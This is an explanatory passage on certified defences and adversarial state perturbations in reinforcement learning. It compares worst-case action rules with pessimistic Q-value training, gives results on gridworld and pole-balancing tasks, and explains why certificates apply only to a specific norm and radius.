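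The maintenance problem, in which a machine wears out on a scale from 0 to 10, suggests why. Servicing the machine costs 2, but waiting until it reaches the last stage costs 5. A cautious agent services the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear rarely makes the agent wait too long, but an extremely cautious agent pays for servicing the machine doesn't need.

At larger radii, the LunarLander bounds can provide little information about the attack. For an ℓ1 radius ε, the total variation distance in the second step is at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. With noise σ = 0.05, this limit is 0.38 at ε = 0.05 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2. The third step can then replace up to 95% of episodes with the worst one assumed possible, so the bound depends mostly on how bad that episode is. This may also be why risk-averse training helped most at large radii.

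### Caution in training or caution in action?

A different kind of guarantee concerns where the agent is. Sun and Zheng's belief-based defence keeps a set of possible true states and takes the action whose lowest Q-value over that set is highest. It applies the same worst-case rule when it learns the Q-values. In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* examined whether the protection comes from using the rule to choose actions or to learn Q-values. If it came from the learning, a trained agent could drop the slow worst-case search.

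The study's variant, PB-GT, uses the worst-case rule to collect experience under attack, but learns with the ordinary Q-learning target. The researchers tested both sets of Q-values with both ways of acting. The next table shows average returns over five training runs in a small continuous world with gold and bombs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. At each step, the attacker tried 32 perturbations and kept the one that led to the lowest Q-value.

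| Q-values | Action rule | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic training | worst case over the set | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic training | trust the observation | 4.4 | −15.4 |
| PB-GT | worst case over the set | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| PB-GT | trust the observation | 4.6 | −17.0 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the worst-case action rule. In pole balancing, the rule protected even an ordinary agent with no further training. At a radius of 0.05, random noise cut that agent's return from 500 to 291, but with the rule the return stayed at 500.

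A larger experiment, with 500 training runs on a 5 by 5 grid, supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Each method was judged by its worst return across 21 learned attackers and no attack. On this measure, the worst-case rule beat trusting the observation in 89.6% of runs with pessimistic Q-values and 76.4% with PB-GT's. Pessimistic training added a smaller benefit. Yet the full defence's worst return averaged −744, where wandering until the 1,000-step limit gives −1,000. Without an attack it averaged −687, compared with 7 for an ordinary agent. Its set usually still held three or four cells, some of them next to the bomb, and in about 70% of episodes it wandered until the step limit.

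The attackers' access mattered here too. The agent averaged −159 against attackers trained on this defence when they could not see its set of possible states, and −435 when they could.

For the two larger tasks, the researchers used the known physics to build a set that is guaranteed to contain the true state, as long as the attacker stays within the radius. The return has no such guarantee, because the Q-values are learned estimates and the agent checks only 9 or 16 points in the set. When the researchers doubled the radius in a pole-balancing test with two runs, the average worst return fell from 500 to 140. The rule also made each decision between 2.3 and 34 times slower, depending on the task.

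### What lies outside the certified set

A certificate applies only to the norm and radius used in its proof. A proof for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1/255 doesn't cover a uniform brightness change of two grey levels, let alone a paddle that moves by a pixel or a pedestrian who vanishes from the image. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that terms like "certified defence" can sound more convincing to non-experts than they should.

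Some proofs carry over to another norm, but the guaranteed radius can shrink. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to r/√d, where d is the number of inputs. On an 84-by-84 frame, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 1.5 grey levels to every pixel, although it also covers changing a single pixel by half the brightness scale.

A successful attack shows that an agent is unsafe, but a failed proof leaves the question open. In the two-input example, the intervals fail to prove the action safe at a radius of 0.2, where it is safe, and at 0.35, where it isn't. Trying an attack settles the question immediately at 0.35. At 0.2, every attack would fail too, and only a tighter proof could show that the agent is safe.
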